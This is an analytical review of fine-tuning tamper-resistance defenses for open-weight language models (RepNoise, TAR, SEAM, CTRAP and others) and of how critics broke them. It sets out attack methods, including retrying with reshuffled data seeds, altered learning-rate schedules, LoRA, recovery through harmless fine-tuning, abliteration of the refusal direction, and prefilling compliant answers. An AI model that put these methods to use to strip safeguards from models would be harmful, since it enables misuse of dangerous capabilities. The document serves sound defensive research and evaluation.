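The learning rate limit is harder to judge. Qi and colleagues note that the restriction to certain rates was "not explicitly stated as part of the assumed threat model", but they mostly kept to it in their own tests. That was generous, but it had some justification, because anyone who reads the whole RepNoise paper learns that higher rates defeat the defense.

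On the other hand, the developers had no prior reason to think attackers would avoid high learning rates. They found the limit when the defense failed in their own tests. If developers could exclude every failure they found in testing, their tests could never refute a claim, however broad. This team had particular reason to include the learning rate in the threat model, since they had already predicted that attackers would try several rates.

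It seems fairest to treat the warning as a correction to the broad claim that RepNoise is effective "even when attackers have access to the weights". That claim is too strong even for attackers who use BeaverTails. Under the formal threat model, the attack at a higher learning rate is an in-budget break unless 10,000 examples exceed the attacker's budget, which is hard to believe given what such an attack costs. The same attack is out of budget under the corrected claim, which covers only the tested conditions. A critic who repeats the attack would add little, because the developers reported it first.

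### Five runs in a different order

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published a re-test that largely avoided this dispute by using the three learning rates from the main results. They downloaded the defended Llama-2-7B-Chat that the developers had released and used the developers' code, data, settings and classifier. With everything unchanged, they reproduced the published scores.

The original code read the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues changed only this, shuffling the examples at random, as is routine in machine learning. They then ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At the middle and highest learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

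This attack counts as a break within the stated limits under either reading of the claim. The attackers used no more data per run than the developers had, at the same learning rates, and neither the threat model nor the warning about higher rates covers the order of the examples. The published scores were accurate and fell within the range of the five runs, but they came from a single order that an attacker has no reason to use.

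Even if the budget has to cover all five runs, they cost little. Rosati and colleagues report that an attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes on average, on a computer that rented for 1.40 Canadian dollars an hour. Five runs would therefore take 130 minutes and cost about three dollars. Hardly any real attacker would have a budget too small for that.

Repetition also makes occasional failures serious. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

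1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defense that holds in 80% of runs would have about a 67% chance of failing at least once in five runs and about an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten.

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a widely used training program from Hugging Face. These attacks succeeded more consistently and left RepNoise about as vulnerable as the undefended model. The two programs calculate training error slightly differently, so the attacks weren't identical. They still count as in-budget breaks because the threat model covers harmful fine-tuning in general and doesn't require attackers to use the developers' code. Repeated runs also exposed weaknesses in TAR, the other defense they examined.

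The developers had seen a related problem themselves. One of their appendix tables gives scores of 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 for three random seeds at the highest of the three learning rates with 10,000 examples. According to the accompanying text, the defense held on the third seed, which contradicts the table. The seeds appear to have been used to train the defense, not to run the attack. If so, the table is less damaging than the re-test, since a developer can train several defended models and release the one that holds up best.

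### Recovery from harmless examples

The developers also wrote that RepNoise should work because it removes information about harmful representations, making that information hard for attackers to recover. Qi and colleagues tested this explanation with their check for hidden knowledge, fine-tuning the released model on 100 harmless examples. In one set, the answers presented the assistant as a different, obedient character. The other set contained ordinary questions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. The model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions, although neither set included any harmful questions or answers.

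The model must therefore have kept the information it needed for harmful answers. This counts against the explanation whatever the attacker's resources, because the explanation is about what the released model contains. If the recovery had taken a million harmless examples, the defense would have been hard to undo, which might be valuable, but the information would still have been in the model, provided that none of the examples had supplied it.

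Even if RepNoise was never meant to erase everything a harmful answer might draw on, that doesn't support the claim that the ability is difficult to recover. A model that knows about shops and cash registers could probably work out some advice on theft without any specifically harmful knowledge.

The result doesn't change the scores in the developers' table, which concern training on harmful data. It also isn't a break within the formal threat model's limits, because the attacker in that model uses a harmful dataset. But Rosati and colleagues separately reported that RepNoise defends against harmless fine-tuning, and even their own figures offer little support for that claim. After training on ten examples of an obedient assistant, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.02 to 4.2 for the undefended model and from 1.03 to 3.4 for a version of RepNoise. After training on about 52,000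 Alpaca examples, the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one, with its score rising from 1.16 to 2.13, compared with 1.02 to 1.68 without the defense.

Their direct evidence for removal was also weak for the model they released. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's representations whether a text was harmful. It was significantly less accurate on an early version of RepNoise than on the undefended model. On the version in the main results, its accuracy was on average only 0.3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The file name of the model that Qi and colleagues tested shows the same setting as this later version. Recognizing harmful text isn't the same as knowing how to write it, so the classifier results don't establish whether the information was removed, but they gave little reason to expect that it was.

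*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, still describes RepNoise as a shift toward eliminating usable information about harmful tasks from a model's representations. That is a fair description of the aim, but the 2024 re-test gives good reason to doubt that RepNoise achieved it in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The re-test covered only that one released model. The developers also reported low scores for Llama-2-13B-Chat and four small Qwen models, though in some cases the attacked model could no longer write coherent sentences. Experiments on models from 2023 and early 2024 can't show how RepNoise would do on the much more capable open-weight models of 2026.

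## TAR and the cut from 5,000 steps to 500

RepNoise never set a fixed number of steps for attackers. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) did, but the number later changed. In the September 2024 version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the final version, from February 2025, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds". Between the two versions, Qi and colleagues largely undid the safeguard with attacks of 1,000 steps, which is within the original limit of 5,000 but twice the final limit of 500.

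### Scrambling the knowledge

In their main experiments, the developers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, training a separate model for each subject.

TAR begins with a fairly ordinary unlearning method called Random Mapping. The developers assign each token a fixed random vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction. When the model reads biology text, they train it to make its representation of each token point in that token's random direction in every layer. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions on other text accurate. Like RepNoise, the method replaces meaningful representations with noise.

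In the final version of the paper, the resulting model scored 27.3% on the WMDP biology questions before any attack, which is close to guessing, but averaged 61.6% after the fine-tuning attacks the developers used as tests. The undefended model scored 70.5%.

### Rehearsing the attack

In the next stage, the developers play the attacker. They repeat the following round 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
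2. At intervals during this simulated attack, measure how uncertain the copy still is about biology text kept out of the attack.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would increase that uncertainty.
4. Apply the change to the original model, together with a correction that protects its performance on other text, and discard the copy.

In symbols, they look for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

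where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack and E is the average over the different simulated attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the attacked model is still unable to predict biology text. L_retain is the model's error on other text, plus a penalty if its representations of that text drift away from those of the starting model. The two λs (lambdas) set the balance between these aims. In the September version, raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 brought the average score after an attack down from 40.8% to 31.3%, but it also reduced general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.9%.

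The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. An attacker who fine-tunes a model is trying to reduce its prediction error, so the obvious defense is to make that error as large as possible. When the developers tried this, the model learned to make the error explode in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximizing entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

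H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i as the next one. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. The attacker's error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. It would also be about 11.76 if every token were equally likely.

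With entropy as the target, the simulated attacker's error eventually stayed high through all 64 steps. In a longer test of 1,000 steps, it never dropped below 7. An error of 7 means the attacked model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e⁻⁷, or about one in 1,100. The same attack on a model protected by another unlearning method, LLMU, brought the error down to a dangerous level in under 20 steps.

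The method doesn't guarantee that resistance to 64 steps of attack will extend to 1,000. Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the model after 64 steps would take too much computation, so the developers assume that a small change carries through the attack unaltered. This is a common shortcut in machine learning, but it means that the claim about longer attacks depends entirely on experiments.

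The method also takes a lot of compute. The 750 rounds add up to 48,000 simulated attack steps, 96 times as many as in a single 500-step attack, though the developer only has to run them once.

### The evidence for thousands of steps

For the September version, the developers ran 28 fine-tuning attacks on the biology model, varying the data, learning rate, batch size and other settings. Afterwards the model scored 31.3% on average, compared with 57% to 60% for models treated with four other unlearning methods. They also fine-tuned the defended model on economics text, which improved its economics score from 56.7% to 64.2% without raising its biology score. So people could still customize the model for at least some harmless purposes.

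TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After five attacks, jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% without TAR. Qi and colleagues considered this improvement marginal and tested only the unlearning version.

Most of the 28 attacks ran for 1,000 steps. Only two ran for 5,000, both on the same biology dataset, which the developers had kept out of the defensive training. The abstract's claim of "thousands of steps" therefore depended mainly on two runs.

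The test attacks also weren't independent of the defense. TAR's developers added some of them after finding that they broke earlier versions. One of these attacks combined biology text with other text. When the developers added a similar attack to those simulated in training, the test attack's score fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues presented this as evidence that developers can patch particular weaknesses, but it also suggests that TAR may protect poorly against attacks its developers didn't think to simulate.

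### How an average hid two failures

Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, and TAR didn't withstand either. The developers reported these failures in their analysis and expected that future work could easily fix them. They didn't mention the failures in the abstract, and the average in their main table barely reflects them.

Suppose each LoRA attack brought the biology score to 65%. The other 26 attacks would then have to average

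(28 × 31.3 − 2 × 65) / 26 ≈ 28.7%

for the overall average to come out at 31.3%. The two failures would have raised the average by less than three points. If the developers had given full fine-tuning and LoRA equal weight, the average would have been about 47%. And an attacker who picks the better method would get 65%.

Qi and colleagues pointed out that 20 of the 28 attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same collection of biology text, with different settings. An average over the attacks therefore depends on how many variations of each one the developers included. Adding ten more failed variations of full fine-tuning would make the defense look better without making it stronger. Someone who wants the average case, perhaps because most attackers are careless, would still need to weight the attacks by how often people are likely to use them.

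The developers' own LoRA results also show that the broad September claim in the abstract was already false. The developers described the attacker as having unrestricted access to the weights and enough computing power for, say, 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Both LoRA attacks in their tests lasted 1,000 steps, which was within that budget, and both broke the defense.

### The same attacks with other seeds

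To test whether attacks that had failed would keep failing, Qi and colleagues reran three of the full fine-tuning attacks from the September version. They used the developers' own code and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. These scores all fell within the range of the new runs. But in the best of its five runs, each attack raised the score to over 60%, close to the model's score before any unlearning.

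In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some random starting conditions and failed from others. TAR still resisted tampering better than a model without safeguards, but Zhang considered the inconsistency a critical risk because a single success is enough for misuse.

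To find out why some runs failed, Qi and colleagues looked at the first few steps, where very large gradients moved the weights in large jumps. They suspected that these jumps damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover the knowledge. TAR's developers had rejected their earlier training target because it disrupted only the attacker's first few steps, yet much of the finished defense seems to have worked in a similar way.

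The testers used this to build an adaptive attack. They modestly changed the learning-rate schedule to keep training stable at the start, and kept the same data and number of steps. The attack then succeeded consistently, without needing a lucky random seed. It took no more computation than the original attack, so TAR added little or no work for an attacker who knows about the weakness.

Qi and colleagues also used the same schedule to fine-tune the model on text that the developers had wanted it to remember, which shouldn't contain the knowledge the developers had tried to remove. The biology score largely recovered anyway. As with RepNoise, this means the model had kept much of the knowledge and the defense had only made it harder to use. Qi and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful with words like "unlearning" and "forgetting".

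### A model that struggles with arithmetic

The re-test also showed that TAR damaged the model more than the original evaluation suggested. The developers had measured usefulness mainly with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Qi and colleagues added tests in which the model has to write out a solution:

| Test | Undefended model | TAR, second biology model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
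| School math problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |

They found that the model often wrote nonsense, even when asked harmless biology questions such as what microbiology is. It also complied with more harmful requests in other areas than the original model did (32.2% versus 22.2% on one test), possibly because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training.

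A safeguard that leaves a model unable to do school math is hard to recommend for release, however many steps it withstands. Few people would want to use such a model, so developers who want their models adopted would have little reason to apply the safeguard.

### Two faults in the data

The developers found and corrected two of their mistakes. In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had been contaminated. According to Qi and colleagues, it contained many biology-related texts, so the training had been protecting some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The developers released a second model and asked people to use it for evaluations.

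Qi and colleagues had already tested the first model and found a weakness that required no fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability. The first model scored about 25% this way, but over 45% when they put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read its written answers. The second model no longer had this problem, but it was much worse at answering harmless biology questions. At the developers' request, Qi and colleagues used the second model for most of their experiments, including the repeated attacks.

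The other fault concerned the order of the data. In an appendix to the final version, Tamirisa and colleagues explain that a data-loading error had exposed the model during defensive training to the same orderings they later used in their test attacks. An attack with a new seed presents the text in an order that wasn't used in that training. This would explain why the published attacks failed and some of the repetitions succeeded, especially if the defense depends on what happens in the first few steps.

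The developers also replied that the defense holds across different seeds when attacks are limited to 500 steps. This directly answers the problem of lucky seeds, but it is a weaker answer to the change of schedule, because a defense can hold across many seeds under one schedule and fail under another.

### What changed between the versions

| | September 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
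| Example of the attacker's limit | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Attacks on the biology model | 28 | 26 |
| Jailbreak prompts | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Biology score before an attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Average biology score after an attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The two missing attacks are probably the 5,000-step ones, since the numbers match and the new limit would rule them out. The developers also toned down the end of the abstract. In September they wrote that their results showed that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem", but in the final version they wrote only that progress on it is possible.

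The final scores still show a large effect. In biology, the undefended model scored 70.5%, which is 45.5 points above chance. After an attack, the defended model averaged 35.2%, or 10.2 points above chance, so the attacks recovered about 22% of the original advantage. Defended models averaged 27.1% in chemistry and 28.6% in cybersecurity after attacks, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for undefended models. The defense also lowered the biology model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%, removing about 30% of its advantage over guessing on subjects that the developers wanted to preserve.

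The average score after an attack rose between the versions, even though the attacks had become shorter. If the attacks were otherwise the same, this suggests that the September tests had been too easy. But the scores before an attack also changed, so the developers had probably retrained the model, which may explain part of the increase.

The new sentence about jailbreak prompts makes sense for a paper about attacks on weights, but it fits poorly with the aim of unlearning. If the knowledge were really gone, no prompt could bring it back, and the developers wouldn't need to exclude prompts. The chat format that exposed the first model wasn't a jailbreak, since people normally use Llama 3 in that format.

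### Is the budget for one run or for all of them?

Because attackers can retry, as the RepNoise re-test showed, it matters whether a limit on steps applies to each run or to all the attacker's runs together. Suppose an attacker can afford 5,000 steps in total and every run has a 20% chance of success, whatever its length:

| Steps per run | Number of runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
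| 5,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 67% |
| 500 | 10 | 89% |

In reality a shorter run would probably succeed less often, which could reverse the order. But the table shows that a defense can't be judged by the longest run it survived, because an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power may do better with many short attempts.

In September, the developers described a limit on the attacker's computing power, which sounds more like a total across runs than a limit on each run. The re-test's five runs of 1,000 steps would just fit within a total of 5,000 and fall well within a limit of 5,000 per run. The attack with the modified schedule and the LoRA attacks didn't need repeated tries, so they count as breaks within the limit on either reading. Under the final limit of 500 steps, even a single run of 1,000 steps is too long.

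A total is hard to apply to open weights because developers can't know how many attempts there will be. Stating a limit for each run, and the probability that a run within that limit succeeds, would be more informative.

Testing such a claim takes far more runs than researchers usually do. To keep the chance of any success in ten tries below 5%, each try can succeed no more than about 0.5% of the time. If a developer tests five seeds and all five attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five attacks in a row would fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 0.5% would take about 600 failed attacks in a row. The number of seeds tested is therefore an important part of any report that a defense holds across seeds.

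Attackers need fewer runs than that, and each run takes little computation. The attack with the highest compute estimate from Qi and colleagues would take about seven hours on a processor performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, a modest rate for data-center hardware. Five runs would take about a day and a half.

### A broken defense or a corrected paper

TAR's developers set a limit of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, then lowered it to 500 after critics broke the defense in 1,000. This can be seen as moving the goalposts. Qi and colleagues explicitly kept to the original threat model, and the later edit doesn't change the fact that their attack was within the budget at the time. Someone who reads only the final version of the paper might wrongly conclude that the critics had ignored the threat model.

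But the developers also did much of what researchers should do when they discover an error. They disclosed the data-loading fault, reduced their claim and reported a worse average. They also discussed the re-test with the people conducting it, who thanked three of them for their feedback. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2025, where Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR with the reduced claim and Qi and colleagues warned against relying too much on such methods in their current state. A defense that fails against a longer attack may still deserve credit for withstanding a shorter one. If researchers treated every such correction as an evasion, they would give each other a reason to defend false claims.

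So the September claim was refuted, but the February claim must be judged on attacks of up to 500 steps. The re-test doesn't settle whether that claim holds, because its runs lasted 1,000 steps and the testers reported the biology scores at the end. Some of those runs may already have succeeded by step 500, which would contradict the February claim too.

The correction is weak because nothing about real attackers explains the new limit. In September, the developers gave 1,000 to 5,000 steps as an example of "reasonable compute limits", and attackers' budgets did not shrink over the following winter. In an October 2024 talk on Tamirisa et al., co-author Mantas Mazeika noted that putting a model on the internet gives it to everyone, including terrorist groups. For such a group, the next 500 steps would take only a few more hours. The lower limit makes the claim more accurate, but a defense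 that holds only that long is less useful against the people it is supposed to stop.

In both versions, the developers wrote "such as" before the number of steps, so 500 is only an example of how many the attacker can run. Their one firmer limit is a significant fraction of the original training cost, and an attack of 1,000 steps falls far below that. A critic could reasonably argue that such an attack is still within the final threat model. The developers could reply that they promised only hundreds of steps in the abstract, and the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

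### Wording a claim that others can test

Qi and colleagues ask developers to state whether a defense is meant to survive harmless fine-tuning by ordinary users, resist a specified range of deliberate attacks, or resist any attacker. If developers claim a specified range, they should list the kinds of modification it includes and test the defense against them with adaptive attacks. Qi and colleagues also want several measures of safety and usefulness, because any single score may hide a failure.

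With invented numbers, a claim of this kind about TAR might be that full fine-tuning for at most 500 steps per run, on the listed data and within the listed settings, left the biology score below 40% in all 50 runs. The developers would add that the claim doesn't cover LoRA and that the defended model fails most school math problems. This is much less impressive than "hundreds of steps", but a critic would know exactly which attacks could refute it, and a company deciding whether to release a model would know the defense's limits and drawbacks.

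Summaries rarely include such qualifications. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that TAR "resists hundreds of steps on an 8B-parameter model". That matches the final abstract and adds the model's size, but it doesn't mention that the outcome can depend on the seed, or that two LoRA attacks had already succeeded in the developers' own tests.

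## Attackers who change the objective or skip fine-tuning

Most of the attacks on RepNoise and TAR followed the developers' expectations fairly closely. The critics fine-tuned the model and varied the order of the data, the learning rate or the number of steps. Two studies first released in May 2026 cover attackers who behave differently. In one, the attacker trains the model both to be harmful and to stay competent, and in the other, the attacker doesn't train the model at all. These cases concern the class of attacks A in a defense's claim more than the budget B, so they test whether a developer can reasonably exclude an entire kind of attack. Both studies have weaknesses, and the main experiment in the first changed within five months.

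### Models designed to destroy themselves

Some developers try to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced the term "self-destructing models" in 2023, but their method mainly tried to keep a model from learning harmful tasks while leaving it easy to fine-tune for harmless ones. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a defense designed to make a model trained on harmful answers lose its general abilities too.

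SEAM relies on two gradients. One, g_a, comes from harmful questions and answers, and the other, g_b, from ordinary ones. The developers train the model to minimize

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

L_unlearn raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_refuse is the error on refusals, which the model should keep giving. The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the gradients oppose each other, a step that reduces the error on harmful answers increases the error on ordinary text.

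Calculating exactly how each weight affects this angle would take far too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing gradients at slightly different weights. This keeps SEAM's computation fairly low, with a default of 500 training steps, about 1% of the number in TAR's simulated attacks.

The SEAM paper reports that its defense puts attackers in a "no-win situation", where a mild attack leaves the model harmless and an intense one leaves it unusable. In its threat model, the attacker has full access to the weights and can choose the learning rate and other settings, which is more than RepNoise's tested claim allowed. But the paper defines the attack as fine-tuning on a set of harmful questions and answers, and it assumes that the defender has similar data.

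Other defenses set the same kind of trap in different ways. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed, meaningless token. SDD pairs harmful questions with good answers to unrelated questions, which is meant to make later harmful training damage the model's ability to follow any instruction. Token Buncher applies the idea to attackers who use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

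### Fifteen defenses and the attackers they expect

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses into two strategies. Twelve, including RepNoise, TAR and Henderson's early method, use anchoring, which is meant to block the model's progress toward harmful behavior. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, use self-destruction, which lets the attacker make progress but is meant to ruin the model in the process.

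They also grouped the defenses by what the developers prepared for:

| What the developers prepared for | Examples |
|---|---|
| A limited disturbance of the weights or representations | Vaccine, VAA, Unlearn-Smooth |
| Harmful representations already in the model | RepNoise |
| A short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| An attack that damages ordinary abilities through a trained link | SEAM, SDD |

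A developer can train a model to withstand a simulated attack, or to become less capable as it learns to give harmful answers, but nothing guarantees that this preparation will last once an attacker has the weights and can train them differently. For example, SEAM's gradients may oppose each other in the released model but stop doing so after a few hundred training steps.

### Harmful and still capable

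The first version of the paper, *One Step to the Side*, counted an attack as successful only if the model gave harmful answers and kept its general abilities. Zloczower and colleagues argued that existing defenses all assumed an attacker who sought only harmful answers. Their own attacker sought both, adding a term to the training objective that rewards good answers to harmless requests.

A simple calculation shows why this is a problem for self-destruction. Suppose the harmful and harmless gradients both have length 1, and their cosine is c. For a small step of size η, the errors change approximately as follows:

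| Attacker's objective | Error on harmful answers | Error on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | −η | −ηc |
| Both, weighted equally | −η(1 + c) | −η(1 + c) |

With c = −0.8, an attacker who cares only about harm reduces the harmful error by η and raises the harmless error by 0.8η, as SEAM's developers intended. An attacker who pursues both goals reduces both errors by 0.2η. That attacker progresses at a fifth of the speed but never triggers the trap. Only perfectly opposed gradients (c = −1) would stop the attack. The calculation covers one small step, and real gradients change as training continues, but it suggests that SEAM's link slows such an attack but doesn't prevent it.

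The argument is weaker for the other defenses. The published attacks on Vaccine, Booster, VAA and CTRAP used data that was only one-tenth harmful, according to an appendix by Zloczower and colleagues, so the developers of these defenses had already tested attackers who also train on harmless data. But including some harmless data is different from trying to preserve the model's general ability. In the version of this test that Vaccine's developers introduced, the harmless examples teach the model to classify short texts as positive or negative, which probably does little for its other skills.

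Zloczower and colleagues tested the four defenses just named, plus SDD and Unlearn-Smooth. The share of harmful answers rose by 20.0 to 73.8 percentage points, depending on the defense and model, with little loss of general ability. They used the same settings against every defense, which is unusual for an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the particular defense. Failing against an untuned attack counts more heavily against a defense than failing only against one tuned to it, but withstanding an untuned attack would be weak evidence that the defense is strong.

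### Some of the defenses had already failed

To show that the new objective caused these failures, Zloczower and colleagues first ran each defense against its developers' own attack settings. The increases in the share of harmful answers, in percentage points, were:

| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | 2.9 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Booster | 15.7 | 10.2 | 34.0 |
| Vaccine | −0.2 | 2.5 | 63.6 |
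| VAA | 56.5 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| SDD | 57.0 | 68.9 | 78.5 |

Unlearn-Smooth, tested on a different model, had an increase of 67.5 points. Only CTRAP held up on all three models. SDD and VAA failed badly even without the new attack. On Llama-3.1, SDD's increase of 78.5 points was larger than the biggest increase reported for the new attack, and it took only 100 harmful examples, each used five times.

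These could be in-budget breaks, which would be more serious than the finding the critics emphasized. But they don't clearly refute the developers' results, because Zloczower and colleagues trained the SDD and VAA models themselves and used their own collection of attack data. A defense can fail in a replication because it is weak, because its published instructions don't suit another model, or because the replication was flawed. Vaccine's results range from no increase to an increase of 63.6 points, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

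The Unlearn-Smooth test has a more basic problem. Unlearn-Smooth's developers had released a model trained to forget dangerous biology, but the critics measured whether it answered many kinds of harmful questions. A model could therefore fail even if its biology knowledge stayed suppressed.

### The new attack also cost more

The failures of CTRAP, and of Vaccine on two of the models, are better evidence for the new attack, because those defenses had held up under their developers' settings. But the attacker changed the amount of harmful training as well as the objective. CTRAP's own test trains the model for 20 passes over 500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, so the model sees harmful examples 1,000 times. The new attack makes three passes over 20,000 examples, half of them harmful, so the model sees harmful examples 30,000 times.

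A fair test of the two-part objective would keep the amount of harmful training constant and only add or remove the harmless part. Without that comparison, the extra training could explain some or all of the difference. The attack was out of budget both because it used an objective the developers hadn't considered and because it used far more data than they had tested.

But the extra computation wouldn't stop a real attacker. Each text has at most 512 tokens, so the whole attack covers at most about 31 million tokens. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, this would take less than two hours on two data-center processors.

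By the October 2026 version, Zloczower and colleagues had made extra training the paper's subject. They dropped the harmless term from the main attack and trained on harmful examples for longer, up to 3,375 steps. They tested six defenses on four models at three learning rates, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness score rose by an average of 0.372, with increases from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

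This makes the original explanation less convincing. If training longer on harmful data alone often works, an attacker may not need to train for competence separately. Llama-2 defended with Vaccine became more capable during the attack, with its score on general questions rising from 0.451 to 0.537.

The October results are also less uniform than a count of 72 out of 72 suggests, because a rise in harmfulness alone doesn't meet the two-part success condition from May. VAA, which is classified as an anchoring defense, ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241 on Qwen3, but its ability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, close to guessing. On Zephyr, another open-weight model, VAA's harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069, though the defended model started with much less ability than the undefended one (0.425 compared with 0.664). CTRAP was designed to collapse under attack, but on Zephyr its harmfulness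 rose to 0.521 while its ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, a smaller loss than VAA's on Qwen3.

Each run used only one random seed, and the critics acknowledge that three passes through the data are a finite budget too. They conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning, which is a weaker claim than the one in May but better supported by the evidence. Like TAR's developers, they changed their claims after publication, so anyone citing the paper for its two-part objective should specify the version.

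### What untested defenses can tell us

Zloczower and colleagues treated their attack as covering RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, but they reported no results for any of them. The six defenses they tested include none from RepNoise's group. They based the broader conclusion on the classification, reasoning that an attack that violates an assumption shared by several defenses should work against all of them.

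That prediction is reasonable, but it is better supported for some defenses than for others. SEAM relies directly on a link between harmful training and lost ability, so the calculation above gives a specific reason to expect trouble. SDD, the tested defense in the same group, creates its link very differently and had already failed under its developers' settings. TAR simulates 64 steps, while Booster and CTRAP, which are in its group, look only one step ahead, so Booster's failure provides little evidence about how much the additional steps help.

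Critics should meet the same standard as developers. If a developer who tests four learning rates shouldn't claim resistance to all fine-tuning, a critic who tests six defenses shouldn't claim to have broken fifteen. RepNoise and TAR had already failed in other tests, but that doesn't mean Zloczower and colleagues broke them too.

The second study provides some of the missing evidence. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) fine-tuned several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from a harmless classification task. Afterwards, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of the test questions. RepNoise reduced this only to 75.8% and SEAM to 73.4%, while TAR reduced it to 50.4%. SEAM's trap apparently didn't work in this test, since a model that had destroyed itself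 probably wouldn't give so many answers that a classifier counts as harmful.

These results fit the prediction for RepNoise and SEAM fairly well, but the one for TAR only partly. They don't refute SEAM's published claim, because its developers assumed that the defender's and attacker's data would be similar, while Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on one collection of harmful conversations and attacked it with another.

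### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues focused mainly on attackers who suppress a model's refusals without fine-tuning. They tested two known methods.

The first attack is abliteration. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in many models depend largely on a single direction in the internal activations. Abliteration estimates this direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. The second attack is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block this, but someone with the weights controls all the text the model reads.

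Neither method uses gradients or training steps. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AdvBench and HarmBench, like BeaverTails, are collections of harmful requests.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original refusals | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
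| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Original refusals | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Original refusals | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM does well until someone uses abliteration, and then it does almost as badly as ordinary refusal training. Abliteration doesn't set off its trap because the trap works through the gradient of harmful training, which abliteration never computes. The attacked model also stays useful. When one abliterated version handled all requests, SEAM's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

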